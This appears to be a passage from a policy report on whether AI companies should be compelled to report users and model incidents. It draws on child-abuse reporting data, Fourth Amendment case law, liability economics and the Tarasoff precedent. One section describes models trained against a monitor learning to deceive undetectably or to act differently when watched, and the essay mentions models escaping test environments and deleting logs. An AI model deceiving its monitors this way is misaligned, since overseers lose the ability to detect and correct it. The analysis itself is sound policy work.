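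| Period | Reports | Pieces of content | Pieces per report |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| January–June 2024 | 947 | 3,252 | 3.4 |
| January–June 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 | 1.0 |
| January–June 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 | 1.0 |

Between the first two periods, reports rose 79-fold but pieces of content only 23-fold. OpenAI was therefore filing more than three times as many reports per piece of content, so part of the rise reflects how it divided material into reports. It can also file several reports about one user or one picture. The company attributed the increase partly to heavy investment in the second half of 2024. More people were also using ChatGPT, so the figures can't show how much of the rise came from worse behaviour and how much from better detection.

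OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (April 2026) recommended that companies have people review flags before reporting them, and group reports by user or incident instead of sending one per file. In the following months, OpenAI's own reports still averaged one piece of content each. This doesn't prove that OpenAI ignored its own advice, since some users may upload only one picture.

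None of these counts shows how many reports were correct. NCMEC's published data mostly measure whether reports are complete. In 2025, NCMEC classed 18.8 million reports as having enough information for police to act on and another 4.5 million as "informational," meaning that they lacked information or concerned a picture that companies had already reported many times. (These add up to more than the total of 21.3 million, probably because some reports went to several countries.) In 2022, NCMEC considered only 49% of reports actionable.

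Some companies' reports are much more complete than others'. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* summarizes NCMEC's complaints about eight companies that filed 81% of the 2025 reports. Only 4% of the reports from the dating app Grindr included any location, down from 35% a year earlier. Over 90% of those from xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, were unusable at first because they contained so little information about the user. xAI later resubmitted all of them with more detail, so it apparently had the information from the start.

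Police feedback would be a better test of quality, but officers don't have to give any. More than 80% of the Snapchat reports they did comment on were not actionable. Officers may be more likely to comment on bad reports than on good ones, so this figure may not apply to reports that received no feedback.

### Two reports that look the same

Police have trouble even with complete reports. Grossman and colleagues interviewed 66 people, including police officers, prosecutors, defence lawyers and staff at NCMEC and online companies. They found that the main problem was ranking the reports, though there were also too many.

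An officer might receive two reports, each about a person who uploaded one old picture of a child who is now a safe adult. One uploader may have done nothing else illegal, while the other may be abusing a child at home. The officer could not tell from the reports which to investigate first, and would be in much the same position as the agency in the earlier example that had to pick its 500 reports a day at random.

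Estimates of the share of American reports that lead to an arrest range from 5% to 7.6%. One officer estimated that 3.8% of his state's reports in 2022 led police to rescue a child or help one who was being blackmailed with sexual images. That is a good rate for a reporting system, and most of the people interviewed wanted to keep this one, but they believed that police would find more abusers if they could investigate every report fully.

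Limited funding restricts what the task forces can do with these reports. In 2023, they received 908,762 reports and about $40.8 million in federal funding, or roughly $45 per report, and some of that money paid for other work such as training. By comparison, banks say they spend 21 hours on a single suspicious activity report (SAR).

Grossman, Pfefferkorn and Shah (2024) describe in *Challenges in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* how a detective can waste a morning. Three reports concern the same well-known meme, a picture of a naked child that people share as a bad joke. Sharing it is illegal, but the child is not in danger, and the companies did not tick the box for possible memes. In another case, the detective spends half an hour on a horrific video before noticing that the uploader, "bobthecat4", is almost certainly the same person as "bobthecat3", who was named in a report sent to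 local police weeks earlier.

The form also has no structured field for a conversation. Companies can paste the text into a general comments box or attach it as a file, but officers may need a warrant to open the file. Reports about chatbot users would often consist mainly of conversation.

### What has changed since the Stanford study

Congress passed the REPORT Act in April 2024, days after the study came out. The law requires companies to keep reported material for a year, up from 90 days. In July the Tech Coalition, an industry group, published a free guide to filing useful reports (Pfefferkorn, 2024, *Marking Progress in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*).

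The REPORT Act also extended the duty to report to child sex trafficking and online enticement, in which an adult communicates with a child to commit a sexual offence. Companies often have to detect these crimes from conversations. Online platforms filed 8,480 reports of trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). Reports of enticement more than doubled in 2025 to 1.4 million.

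NCMEC believes that the new trafficking figures give a more realistic picture of the crime. They may, since companies previously had no duty to report it. But NCMEC also found "consistency and quality issues" with nearly 1.2 million of Meta's reports on enticement and trafficking, about four-fifths of all reports in those two categories. Police could not pursue many of these 1.2 million reports. Meta (2026) objected to NCMEC's description of its reporting. If NCMEC is right, the duty to report conversations led companies to send many more reports, a large share of them poor, and a similar duty for chatbots could have the same effect.

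Chuck Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, opened an inquiry into the eight companies in April 2026. By August, NCMEC said all eight had significantly improved, according to the committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. Amazon had introduced human review, Snapchat was sending more of the surrounding conversation, and TikTok was sending fewer reports unrelated to children. TikTok had earlier told NCMEC that it was busy with other priorities and couldn't say when it would fix the problem.

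These repairs were fairly simple, and the companies made them without a new law. However, the account comes from NCMEC and a senator who takes credit for the results, and it includes no new figures on how many reports the police can use.

### Why the law requires reports but not searches

Having NCMEC tell companies what to look for and what to send could raise a Fourth Amendment problem. If the government compels a company to search, or presses it too hard, the company becomes the government's agent, and its searches generally need a warrant. Without one, a court can exclude whatever the searches found, along with any evidence that police obtained because of it.

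Three appeals court decisions have shaped the present system:

- In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), the Tenth Circuit held that NCMEC is a government body or agent. NCMEC had opened an email and four attached images without a warrant, so the court ruled the images inadmissible.
- Judge Berzon (2021), in *United States v. Wilson*, held for the Ninth Circuit that investigators need a warrant to open a file if nobody at the company has opened it. This applies even if its hash matches a known image. Two other appeals courts disagree.
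- Judge Forrest (2022), in *United States v. Rosenow*, held for the Ninth Circuit that online companies had not acted as government agents when they searched a user's accounts and reported him. This was the opinion that distinguished mandated reporting from mandated searching.

The *Rosenow* decision was not unanimous. Judge Susan Graber examined the companies' user agreements and concluded that one company had acted as a government agent, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Wrestles with Factors that Make an Electronic Service Provider*. A chatbot company's terms of service could therefore also matter in court.

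Suppose Congress required chatbot companies to run a monitor and send its flags to a regulator, which would pass the worst cases to the police. A court would probably treat the companies as government agents because the law would require them to search conversations. If the police used a flag to find a man with a rifle and a plan, his lawyer could ask the judge to exclude both, along with the conversation.

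OpenAI and Anthropic monitor conversations by choice, for their own reasons, and can pass on what they find. If Congress required the same monitoring, a defendant could argue that the company no longer had a choice. That argument could weaken cases that are sound today.

If flags went straight from the monitor to the regulator, the police might also need a warrant to read them under *Wilson*. When a company's reviewer has read part of a conversation, the police can generally read that part without a warrant. Human review therefore makes a report easier to use in court as well as more likely to be right.

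The risk would be smaller if the regulator used the flags only to study how models behave and never learned who the users were. Courts sometimes allow searches without a warrant when the purpose is to enforce safety rules rather than collect evidence of crimes. No court appears to have decided whether that reasoning covers private conversations with a chatbot.

### Companies that do not look

Because searching is voluntary, the number of reports depends heavily on which companies choose to search. More than 2,000 companies have registered to report to NCMEC, but only about 300 filed anything in 2025, and five of them filed over three-quarters of the reports. In 2023 Facebook filed 17.8 million reports and Apple filed 267. People store and share pictures on many Apple products, so the gap probably has more to do with how hard each company looked than with its users. Section 2258A permits both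 approaches, and it would also permit an AI company to switch off its monitor.

With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient can read a message, so the company running the service can't compare an attached picture with a list of hashes. Meta began encrypting private chats on Messenger by default in December 2023. Its services filed over 30 million reports that year and fewer than 11 million in 2025.

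Encryption almost certainly caused some of this fall, but it is unclear how much. In March 2024 Meta also began bundling, or combining reports of a single viral event such as a meme. NCMEC's Souras told Congress that the organization had expected bundling to reduce the count, and total reports fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024. Bundled reports still cover every user and incident, so the police lose no information and save time. Encryption, however, may prevent Meta from ever detecting a crime.

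Encrypted services can still file reports. WhatsApp, which already encrypted its messages, filed about 4% of all company reports in 2023, presumably based on unencrypted material such as profile pictures and on messages that users reported.

Reports from Google, Microsoft, Discord and X also fell in 2024, although none of them used bundling. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who sponsored the REPORT Act, wrote to all four companies in April 2025 to ask about the decline (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn Launches Inquiry with Tech Companies on Efforts to Protect Kids Online*, 2025). She had to ask because the law does not require companies to explain whether they are finding less abuse because they have reduced their efforts to detect it.

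## How a deployer can report less without becoming safer

Senator Blackburn wanted to know why four companies' reports had fallen, and the count alone could not tell her. If we ignore mistaken reports, the count is the product of three numbers:

reports = dangerous cases × share the company detects × share of detected cases it reports

Suppose a service has 1,000 dangerous cases a year, and its deployer detects 80% of them and reports half of those it detects. The deployer sends 400 reports. That number would fall to 200 if the service became safer and had only 500 cases. It would also fall to 200 if there were still 1,000 cases but the deployer detected only 40% of them.

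A deployer may over-report its users, as banks over-report their customers, but it has reasons to want fewer reports about its own model.

### Six ways to lower the count

Raising the threshold for reporting looks best from outside, because the regulator sees fewer reports and a larger share of them are correct. It may also be a real improvement. In the earlier example of a billion exchanges a day, stricter review helped an overworked agency reach more true cases, even though it dropped 27 true cases a day from the reports. But a company could make the same change either to save the police time or to avoid attention, and its reports would look the same in both cases.

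A company can also report less by reading the legal category narrowly. Suppose a model gets out of its test environment but stays inside the company's network, and staff log this as a configuration error instead of a loss of control. The regulator sees no reports of lost control, just as if no model had got out. The company's lawyers may sincerely believe this reading is correct, since the laws are new and their terms are vague. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns of "null compliance", which was widespread when an earlier AI rule in New York left companies to decide whether it covered them. An outsider who sees no filing can't easily tell whether a company has broken such a rule or falls outside it.

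If a company monitors only a tenth of its conversations, chosen at random, it will send about a tenth as many reports. The share that are correct will stay about the same because the sample is random, so nothing in the reports will look wrong. The company may be doing this to save money or because it promised customers more privacy.

Deleting records sooner has less effect on the count at first, because the company can still report any exchange that its monitor flags immediately. But if it deletes everything after a week, it can't notice an account that is flagged five times over a month, or a chatbot that gradually isolates a user from her family. The regulator would receive few cases with a long history and few answers to its questions about old cases. A company that cares about privacy might adopt the same policy. De Mello Barreto suggests that if lawmakers find a reporting duty too weak,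 they could require AI companies to keep certain records, as banks must.

Customers can also run the model where the company can't see it, such as on a phone or a business's own servers. Hospitals have good reasons to keep patients' conversations on their own systems, and a model on a phone works without a connection. As more customers do this, reports fall, and the company may know no more than the regulator about whether the danger has fallen too. Some companies are also working on ways to run models on encrypted text, which would hide conversations even from the company whose servers process them. Meta's encryption of private chats has already reduced reports of child abuse in a similar way.

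Finally, a company could move a risky service, such as companion chatbots, to a country with few reporting duties. The home regulator would then receive almost no reports of one kind, while the others continued. The company might have moved the service because most of its customers live in that country, or because the country requires their data to stay there. A law that covers every service with local users would still apply, although a regulator may struggle to enforce it against a foreign company.

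The timing of a change is some evidence of the motive. A company that starts deleting records sooner a month before a reporting law takes effect looks suspicious, but companies also commonly review their privacy practices because of a new law. A regulator would learn more from the number of conversations the company monitors, the monitor's threshold and the date of each change, or from an audit of traffic that the monitor did not flag.

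### How monitoring can raise a company's penalties

A company might avoid looking for wrongdoing even when the penalties for it are heavy, as Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, argued. More monitoring, *m*, reduces the number of offences, *k*(*m*), but raises the chance that each one comes to light, *p*(*m*). If the company pays a penalty *F* for every offence the authorities discover, then

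expected penalties = *p*(*m*) × *k*(*m*) × *F*

A little more monitoring changes this total by *F* × (*p*′*k* + *pk*′), where *p*′ and *k*′ are the changes in *p* and *k*. The total therefore rises when

*p*′/*p* > −*k*′/*k*

The left side is the proportional increase in the chance of discovery, and the right side is the proportional fall in offences. If extra monitoring makes discovery 10% more likely but reduces offences by only 5%, expected penalties rise by 4.5%. *F* does not appear in the condition, so a legislature can't solve the problem by raising the penalty, which would only make monitoring more expensive for the company.

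Arlen and Kraakman (1997) give a numerical example in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*. Without monitoring, a company has five offences, each with a one in five chance of discovery. With monitoring, it has three, each with a one in two chance. If the penalty is $10 million for each offence discovered, the company expects to pay $10 million without monitoring and $15 million with it, plus the cost of the monitoring. The public would be better off with monitoring because there would be fewer offences, but the company would choose not to monitor.

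A company's monitoring records can be used against it even if it never reports itself, because the authorities may demand the records or an employee may talk. For example, OpenAI's monitor flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account, and the flag is now central to the lawsuits against the company. If OpenAI had not been monitoring, the plaintiffs might have sued over the lack of monitoring, but they could not have pointed to a warning that the company had read.

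Even when monitoring reduces a company's penalties, the saving may be too small to justify the monitor's price to the company. In a variation by Arlen and Kraakman, monitoring cuts the offences from five to two and raises the chance of discovery to one in three. Suppose each offence does $1 million of harm and the penalty is $3 million. Monitoring then prevents $3 million of harm but saves the company only $1 million. The company would therefore refuse to pay $2 million for a monitor, even though the harm prevented exceeds that price.

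Arlen's argument is about employees, who may behave better if they expect to get caught. An AI model can't be fined, so monitoring reduces its offences only if the company acts on the flags, such as by retraining the model or banning a user. A company that collects flags and changes nothing takes on the extra liability without reducing the harm.

Heavy penalties can still make a product safer, because they give companies a reason to prevent offences. If the company in the first example did no monitoring but cut its offences from five to three by training the model more carefully before release, its expected penalties would fall to $6 million. So a company that monitors less may be spending the money it saves on a better model, and some of the fall in its reports would then reflect fewer offences. Without a monitor, though, it would have trouble finding out what the model did after release.

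Arlen and Kraakman propose making the penalty depend partly on whether the company monitored, investigated and reported as it should. If good monitoring removed the penalty entirely, the company would have no legal reason to avoid monitoring. But it would also not have to pay for the harm its product still did, and might sell too much of a dangerous product. They therefore prefer a high penalty that is reduced, but not to zero, for companies that do their duty. Courts would have to define adequate monitoring, which is hard for a technology that changes every few months. They argue that even a poorly specified duty would lead to some monitoring, whereas a flat penalty might lead to none. In the United States, a legal duty to monitor conversations would also raise the Fourth Amendment problem that child-abuse reporting has so far avoided.

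### Making a report cheaper than silence

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, reach a more hopeful result by adding a lower penalty for those who report themselves. In their model, someone who has broken the law can report it and pay *r*, or stay silent and pay a larger penalty *s* if the authorities find out, which happens with probability *p*. Reporting is worthwhile when

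*r* ≤ *p* × *s*

If the penalty for offenders who report themselves (*r*) equals the chance of being caught (*p*) times the full penalty (*s*), the average penalty for breaking the law is the same as before, so the discount doesn't encourage more offences. The authorities also save money because they no longer need to investigate people who have come forward.

In Arlen and Kraakman's first example, an offence has a one in five chance of being discovered without monitoring and the penalty is $10 million, so the penalty for a self-reported offence should be $2 million. If the monitor finds an offence, the company reports it and pays $2 million. If the monitor misses it, the company still faces a one in five chance of paying $10 million, which is also $2 million on average, so finding an offence no longer raises the company's expected penalty.

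| Company's choice | Offences | Expected penalties |
|---|---:|---:|
| No monitoring | 5 | $10 million |
| Monitoring, with no discount for reporting | 3 | $15 million |
| Monitoring, with a $2 million penalty for reported offences | 3 | $6 million |

With the discount, the company will monitor as long as this costs less than $4 million.

Garoupa (2000), in *Corporate Criminal Law and Organization Incentives*, calculates the discount for a company whose managers also face penalties. A company ends up bearing much of its managers' penalties, because it has to pay them more to accept the risk. The penalty for a reported offence should therefore be

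(*p* × *s*) − (1 − *p*) × manager's penalty

If the manager's penalty is $3 million in the same example, the result is −$400,000, so the government would have to pay the company to report. If only the company pays, the second term disappears and the formula is the same as Kaplow and Shavell's. A law that punished AI executives personally for their models' conduct would therefore need to offer companies a larger discount.

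The model fits existing AI laws only loosely, because the state laws fine companies for failing to report an incident, not for the incident itself. Most of the cost of reporting comes from customers, courts and the press. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that reporting an incident would cost a company $5 million in lost business. If the company doesn't report it and someone else discovers it, the company loses the same $5 million and pays a $1 million fine. Reporting then saves money only if the chance of discovery is above about 83%. If a public backlash against the cover-up would cost another $19 million, that threshold falls to 20%.

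Kaplow and Shavell give three reasons why some offenders stay silent in practice:

- The discount may be too small, and they think real discounts often are.
- Some offenders underestimate the risk of discovery, or don't know that they have broken the law.
- Others know that their own offence is unusually easy to hide.

The last reason matters a great deal for AI. A $2 million penalty for a reported incident is low enough to encourage reporting when the chance of discovery is one in five, but not when the incident is inside a company's own research systems and the chance is one in 100. An offer set for the average incident therefore won't persuade companies to report the ones that outsiders are least likely to find.

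### Cars, factories and vaccines

Volkswagen deliberately hid its diesel cars' emissions from regulators. According to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, its engineers began designing a diesel engine for the American market in 2006 and realized that they could not meet the new emissions limits with a car that enough people would buy. They wrote software that recognized the government's emissions test by its standard, published driving pattern. The car ran its full emissions controls during the test but reduced them on the road, where it emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 cars with such software in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

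Volkswagen's cars passed regulators' laboratory tests, but in March 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published on-road emissions measurements that differed greatly from the laboratory results. Volkswagen employees then chose to disclose as little as possible, and for over 18 months they gave regulators innocent technical explanations. The company later pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstructing justice by destroying documents, and importing the cars under false statements. Its penalties and settlements in the United States came to about $20 billion. One settlement required Volkswagen to test its cars on the road with the same type of portable equipment the researchers had used.

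Volkswagen committed deliberate fraud, so we can't infer much from its case about how often companies quietly stop looking for problems. The case does show that a company can get excellent results on a measure it understands while the harm continues, and that even the threat of enormous penalties may not prevent this when managers think discovery is unlikely. People who measured emissions during ordinary driving, without relying on the company, produced the evidence that exposed Volkswagen.

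The EPA has tried something close to Kaplow and Shavell's discount. Its Audit Policy lowers fines for companies that promptly disclose and correct violations they find themselves. *Big field, small potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) compared these violations with those found by ordinary enforcement. The policy seems to have encouraged some companies to audit themselves, but the violations they disclosed were typically relatively minor and more likely to concern paperwork than emissions.

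Companies that disclosed small offences and hid large ones would produce this pattern, but there are other explanations. Companies that audit themselves may be more careful and have fewer serious violations, or internal auditors may find paperwork errors easier to spot. In any case, a regulator that counted disclosures would have overestimated how much it was learning about pollution. An AI regulator could likewise receive many reports of late forms and minor malfunctions and very few about models that deceive their developers.

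Under-reporting can happen without any motive to hide something. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites evidence that compliance is low even where reporting is mandatory, as with adverse reactions to vaccines. Health workers usually have little to lose by reporting a reaction they did not cause, so many of the missing reports probably went unfiled because workers lacked time or were unsure whether the vaccine was responsible. AI companies would have the same difficulties and also a financial reason to stay silent. The report suggests that reporting works best for risks that companies and regulators both want to reduce, or when the law adds a safe harbour or some other incentive. It also notes that companies can report an event accurately only if they are equipped to monitor for it.

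### What is known about AI companies

There is little evidence that AI companies lower their counts on purpose. There seems to be no documented case of a deployer weakening a monitor, deleting records early or moving a service abroad to avoid reporting.

The nearest cases are not full examples of a deployer reporting less without becoming safer. xAI filed poor child-abuse reports but did not withhold them, and OpenAI had no legal duty to refer the Tumbler Ridge shooter to the police. The California legislature, not OpenAI, wrote the narrow definition that left out a hack by an OpenAI model.

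Some companies have moved in the opposite direction. OpenAI loosened its referral criteria, and Anthropic began keeping traffic to its most capable models for 30 days.

This record is only mildly reassuring. The state reporting laws are so new that companies have had little reporting to avoid. Successful avoidance would also be hard to document, because the company would look like one with nothing to report. Arlen's argument is a good reason to expect avoidance, but nobody has yet measured it in AI.

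### Training a model until the flags stop

A developer can also reduce the number of flags by changing the model. If each flag may lead to a damaging report, the developer has a reason to train the model until the monitor stops flagging it. The public would want this if the flags stopped because the model no longer misbehaved.

Training makes a model more likely to produce whatever scores well. If the monitor supplies part of the score, a deceptive answer that the monitor misses can score as well as an honest one. Training then discourages the deception that the monitor recognizes, and the model may learn either to stop deceiving or to deceive less visibly.

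In an invented example, a model misbehaves in 100 of every 10,000 tasks, and the monitor catches 80 of them. The developer trains the model until the monitor flags nothing. The model now behaves properly in 60 of those 80 tasks, but in the other 20 it still misbehaves in a form the monitor doesn't recognize. The monitor also still misses the 20 cases it missed before, so 40 remain. Flags have fallen by 100% but misbehaviour by only 60%, and the monitor's recall has dropped from 80% to zero.

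To the regulator, the company's incidents would appear to have ended. The developer might believe this too, because training could accidentally make the model behave differently when it is monitored. Volkswagen's engineers, by contrast, had to write software to recognize emissions tests. The developer would also have lost its best evidence of what to fix in the model, which is visible misbehaviour.

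A reporting duty also rewards real fixes. Suppose a law required a report every time a model broke out of its test environment. A developer that only fixed the flaw the model used would have to report again when the model found another one. The developer would do better to train a model that doesn't try to get out. Developers already have reasons to reduce flags, because customers dislike models that deceive them, and a reporting duty adds to that pressure.

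Whether the duty to report leads a developer to fix misbehaviour or hide it depends largely on whether someone checks the model by a method the developer did not use in training. A developer gains little from training that only reduces flags if an outside test, a user's complaint or an employee's warning is likely to reveal the hidden misbehaviour. If the developer uses the same monitor to train the model and to produce figures for the regulator, a fall in flags is weak evidence that the model has improved.

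## Does compelled reporting make people safer?

Nobody seems to have studied yet whether reporting chatbot conversations protects people, which requires counting deaths, injuries and confirmed cases of abuse rather than reports. The closest evidence comes from psychotherapy, where patients also disclose violent thoughts in private. Many American states have long required therapists to act on these disclosures.

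### The therapist's duty to protect

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, told his therapist that he wanted to kill a woman named Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist notified the campus police, who briefly detained Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff. Poddar stopped seeing the therapist and killed Tarasoff two months later.

Her parents sued. *The Tarasoff Rule* (Johnson, Persad and Sisti, 2014) explains that the California Supreme Court ruled in 1974 that therapists must warn people whom their patients foreseeably endanger. In 1976 the court widened this into a duty to use reasonable care to protect the intended victim, by warning the victim, telling the police or taking other necessary steps. The case is an odd precedent for referrals to the police, because the police already knew about Poddar.

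Most states then adopted their own rules. Some require therapists to act on serious threats, while others only permit them to break confidentiality. States adopted these rules in different years, so researchers can compare what happened before and after.

Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, made this comparison for homicides. An earlier version of the study, in Edwards (2011), *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law*, covers the years 1981 to 2003 and estimates roughly this equation for each state and year:

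log(homicide rate) = α × mandatory duty + β × discretionary duty + controls + state effect + year effect

The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states, and the year effect for national changes in crime. The controls include unemployment, police spending and the number of psychologists. After these adjustments, α is the estimated effect of requiring therapists to act.

Edwards found that laws requiring therapists to give a warning raised the homicide rate by about 5%, or 0.4 deaths per 100,000 people. Laws that only permitted a warning had no detectable effect. The increase was larger when Edwards excluded killings by strangers, which makes sense because the duty usually concerns a victim the therapist can identify. Rates of car theft, larceny and robbery mostly did not change with the laws, so a general crime wave is a less likely explanation.

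### How a duty to warn could cost lives

Edwards suggests that patients who learn about the duty hide their violent thoughts or avoid treatment, and that therapists who fear lawsuits turn dangerous patients away. In an invented example, 100 people who confide in therapists would each kill someone if nothing stopped them, and treatment stops 20 of them. A new duty then leads 40 of the 100 to keep quiet or stay away. Treatment stops 12 of the remaining 60. Therapists issue warnings for half of the other 48, and a quarter of those warnings work, stopping 6 more. That makes 18 people stopped, so two more people are killed than before the duty.

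If only 30 people had stopped confiding, the total would have been 21 and the law would have saved a life. With these numbers, the law helps only if fewer than a third of dangerous patients stop confiding.

Edwards did not test whether this is what happened. In surveys, 25% of therapists in the 1970s and 60% in 1993 reported that patients had become more reluctant to discuss violent or sensitive matters. But Edwards points out that therapists may exaggerate the harm because they dislike being liable.

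There is also reason to doubt the 5% increase. Edwards cites a British estimate that people with recent contact with mental health services commit about 10% of homicides. If the American share is similar, killings by this group would have to rise by half to raise the total by 5%. The increase could be spread over more people if the laws also kept some out of treatment altogether, but it would still be very large.

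Many therapists also don't know their own state's rule. Johnson and colleagues describe a survey in which 76% of psychologists chose the wrong description of it. If therapists in Texas and Louisiana believe they have the same duty, the difference between the states' laws should not affect their patients much.

Experts disagree about which states have a duty. Edwards counted 33 states with a mandatory duty, while an earlier review counted 27. The difference comes partly from states such as Alabama and Georgia, whose courts had only indicated that they would impose a duty in a suitable case.

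Many of the laws also date from when crack cocaine was spreading, and Edwards acknowledges that good measures of its use are scarce. The robbery result is somewhat reassuring, since crack would probably have increased robberies too.

*Tarasoff, duty to warn laws, and suicide* (Edwards, 2013) found about 9% more teenage suicides in states with these laws but no effect among adults. If the laws had led many adults to avoid treatment, adult suicides might have risen too. The homicide study is still a good reason to take seriously the danger that people will keep quiet, but its 5% estimate is too uncertain to use as a forecast for chatbots.

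A warning also helps only if the person who receives it knows what to do. In a survey of police in Michigan and North Carolina in 1998 and 1999, 45% of stations had received at least one warning from a mental health professional. Only 24% of officers said their station had a policy on warning potential victims, and 3% had heard of the *Tarasoff* ruling.

### When every adult must report child abuse

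Nearly all American states require professionals such as teachers and doctors to report suspected child abuse. According to the University of New Hampshire, 19 states and territories extend this duty to every adult. Comparing these places with the others shows what happens when the law adds many untrained reporters.

*Universal mandatory reporting policies and the odds of identifying child physical abuse* (Ho, Gross and Bettencourt, 2017) examined records of 204,414 children reported as victims of physical abuse in 2013. States that required everyone to report suspected abuse had no more reports or confirmed cases per capita than other states. But a larger share of their reports came from the public, and each report was less likely to lead to a confirmed case. This difference was almost twice as large for reports from the public as for reports from professionals.

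Some professionals reported less where everyone had a duty to report, according to Penn LDI, a health research institute at the University of Pennsylvania. They may have assumed that someone else would report, but a comparison of states in a single year can't establish that.

Pennsylvania widened its reporting duties after a major sexual abuse scandal. ProPublica's *How Mandatory Reporting Punishes Poor Families* (2023) compared the years before and after, and found thousands more investigations of possible sexual abuse but no increase in confirmed cases. In each needless investigation, officials questioned a family about whether a parent had sexually abused a child.

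Americans make about 4 million referrals of suspected child abuse or neglect a year. Agencies accept about 2 million of these for investigation or another response, and confirm about 600,000. Child Trends' *Mandated Reporting Policies Do Not Promote More Accurate Reporting of Suspected Neglect* (2024) found no overall relationship between the share confirmed and state policies on universal duties to report, anonymous reporting or compulsory training.

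In states with any of these policies, reports of neglect alone were confirmed less often than reports of other abuse. Neglect is hard to define and can look like poverty. Monitors for manipulation have a similar problem, because manipulation is also hard to define and can be confused with other behavior.

A report may be true but go unconfirmed because the investigator found too little evidence. An overworked agency may also confirm fewer real cases. None of these studies tracked whether the children were safer later.

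The studies also measure the effect of widening a duty that professionals already had, so they can't show that children would be equally safe if no teacher had to report anything. An AI company with trained reviewers is more like a teacher than a passer-by, so the results are mainly a warning against a very broad duty. Even for professionals, the law may matter less than personal judgment. In *Survey on Reporting of Child Abuse by Pediatricians*, Berthold, Clemens and colleagues (2022) compared doctors in the United States with doctors in Germany, which has no mandatory reporting law, and concluded that inconsistencies in individual doctors' judgments influenced reporting more than legislation did.

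### Pilots who report their own mistakes

In December 1974 an airliner flew into a hill while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had narrowly missed the same hill after a similar misunderstanding. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the crew that crashed.

NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976 to spread such warnings. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send NASA accounts of near misses and mistakes, including their own. NASA removes the names, looks for patterns and alerts the people who can fix the problem. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, pays for the system but does not normally learn who filed a report.

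A pilot who reports a violation to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension if the FAA learns of it from another source. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the pilot must not have committed another in the previous five years. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

Flying has become much safer since the reporting system began in 1976, but engines, navigation and training have also improved, and no one has separated the system's effect from theirs. The best evidence that it helps comes from individual fixes, such as correcting a confusing chart or runway marking after pilots complained. Reports don't always lead to action. After an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, investigators found years of recorded close calls in the same airspace.

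A similar system would suit reports of model failures. If a model deletes its own logs, other companies can learn from the case without knowing which engineer found it. The same fault may appear in thousands of copies of the model, so one correction can prevent many incidents, and a report is still useful a month later.

Almost none of this applies to reports about a dangerous user. The police need the person's name, possibly within hours. The protection would also go to the wrong party, because a pilot receives leniency for reporting a personal mistake, while a company reports its customer.

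Pilots are aboard the plane, which gives them a reason to be honest that AI companies lack. Fines are also a small part of the harm a report can do to a company, so protection from them might not persuade it to file one. Individual engineers are more like pilots, and confidentiality might do more to persuade them.

### What people stop telling a chatbot

Surveillance can change what people look up even when they have done nothing wrong. In June 2013 Edward Snowden revealed how widely the US government monitored the internet. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney later found that views of Wikipedia articles on subjects such as al-Qaeda and car bombs had dropped by at least a fifth. Reading these articles is legal, and most of the people who stopped were presumably harmless.

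People may have more to hide when they use a chatbot than when they read an encyclopedia. DuckDuckGo polled 1,944 American adults in June 2026. Its *Survey* found that 32% of AI users had told a chatbot something they had kept from friends, family or medical professionals. Only 25% of respondents knew that the authorities can subpoena AI chats. DuckDuckGo did not weight the results, and it sells privacy tools, so it benefits from concern about privacy.

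If most users do not know that officials can read their conversations, they have had little reason to censor themselves, so their present openness is weak evidence of how they would behave under a well-publicized duty to report. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* recounts the furious reaction when OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it might refer users to the police. But angry posts do not show whether anyone stopped using ChatGPT.

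Users can't easily find out which subjects could get them reported. Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026) read 27 public documents from six American AI companies for *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* Only OpenAI limited its referrals to threats to life or physical safety. Anthropic's policy, for example, also covered serious harm to property. None of the six disclosed the specific facts that would lead to a referral. A user who doesn't know the limit may avoid a whole subject, including the parts that would never interest the police.

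The fear can also affect people whom no one intends to report. Cheon and colleagues cite research showing that people may hide suicidal thoughts from clinicians for fear of forced intervention. In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), women who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health worried about surveillance and prosecution. Victims may also stay silent. *It Would've Been So Beautiful*, a study of teenagers who had survived sexual assault, argues that compulsory reporting is incompatible with what they need afterwards.

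People have more reason to be careful about what they type to an AI if prosecutors can charge the conversation itself as a crime. Cheon and colleagues note that some laws on threats were written for threats communicated to another person, so it is unclear whether they cover words typed only to an AI. The woman in Florida who said she used Claude as a diary faces a charge of this kind.

Many people nevertheless want companies to report. In March 2026, a month after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the Angus Reid Institute asked 4,005 Canadians whether AI companies should have a legal duty to report users who discuss illegal or potentially illegal subjects. Forty-five percent said yes if the activity is illegal, and another 32 percent said yes even if it is only potentially illegal (Angus Reid Institute, *Banning children under 16 from social media platforms widely supported by parents*, 2026).

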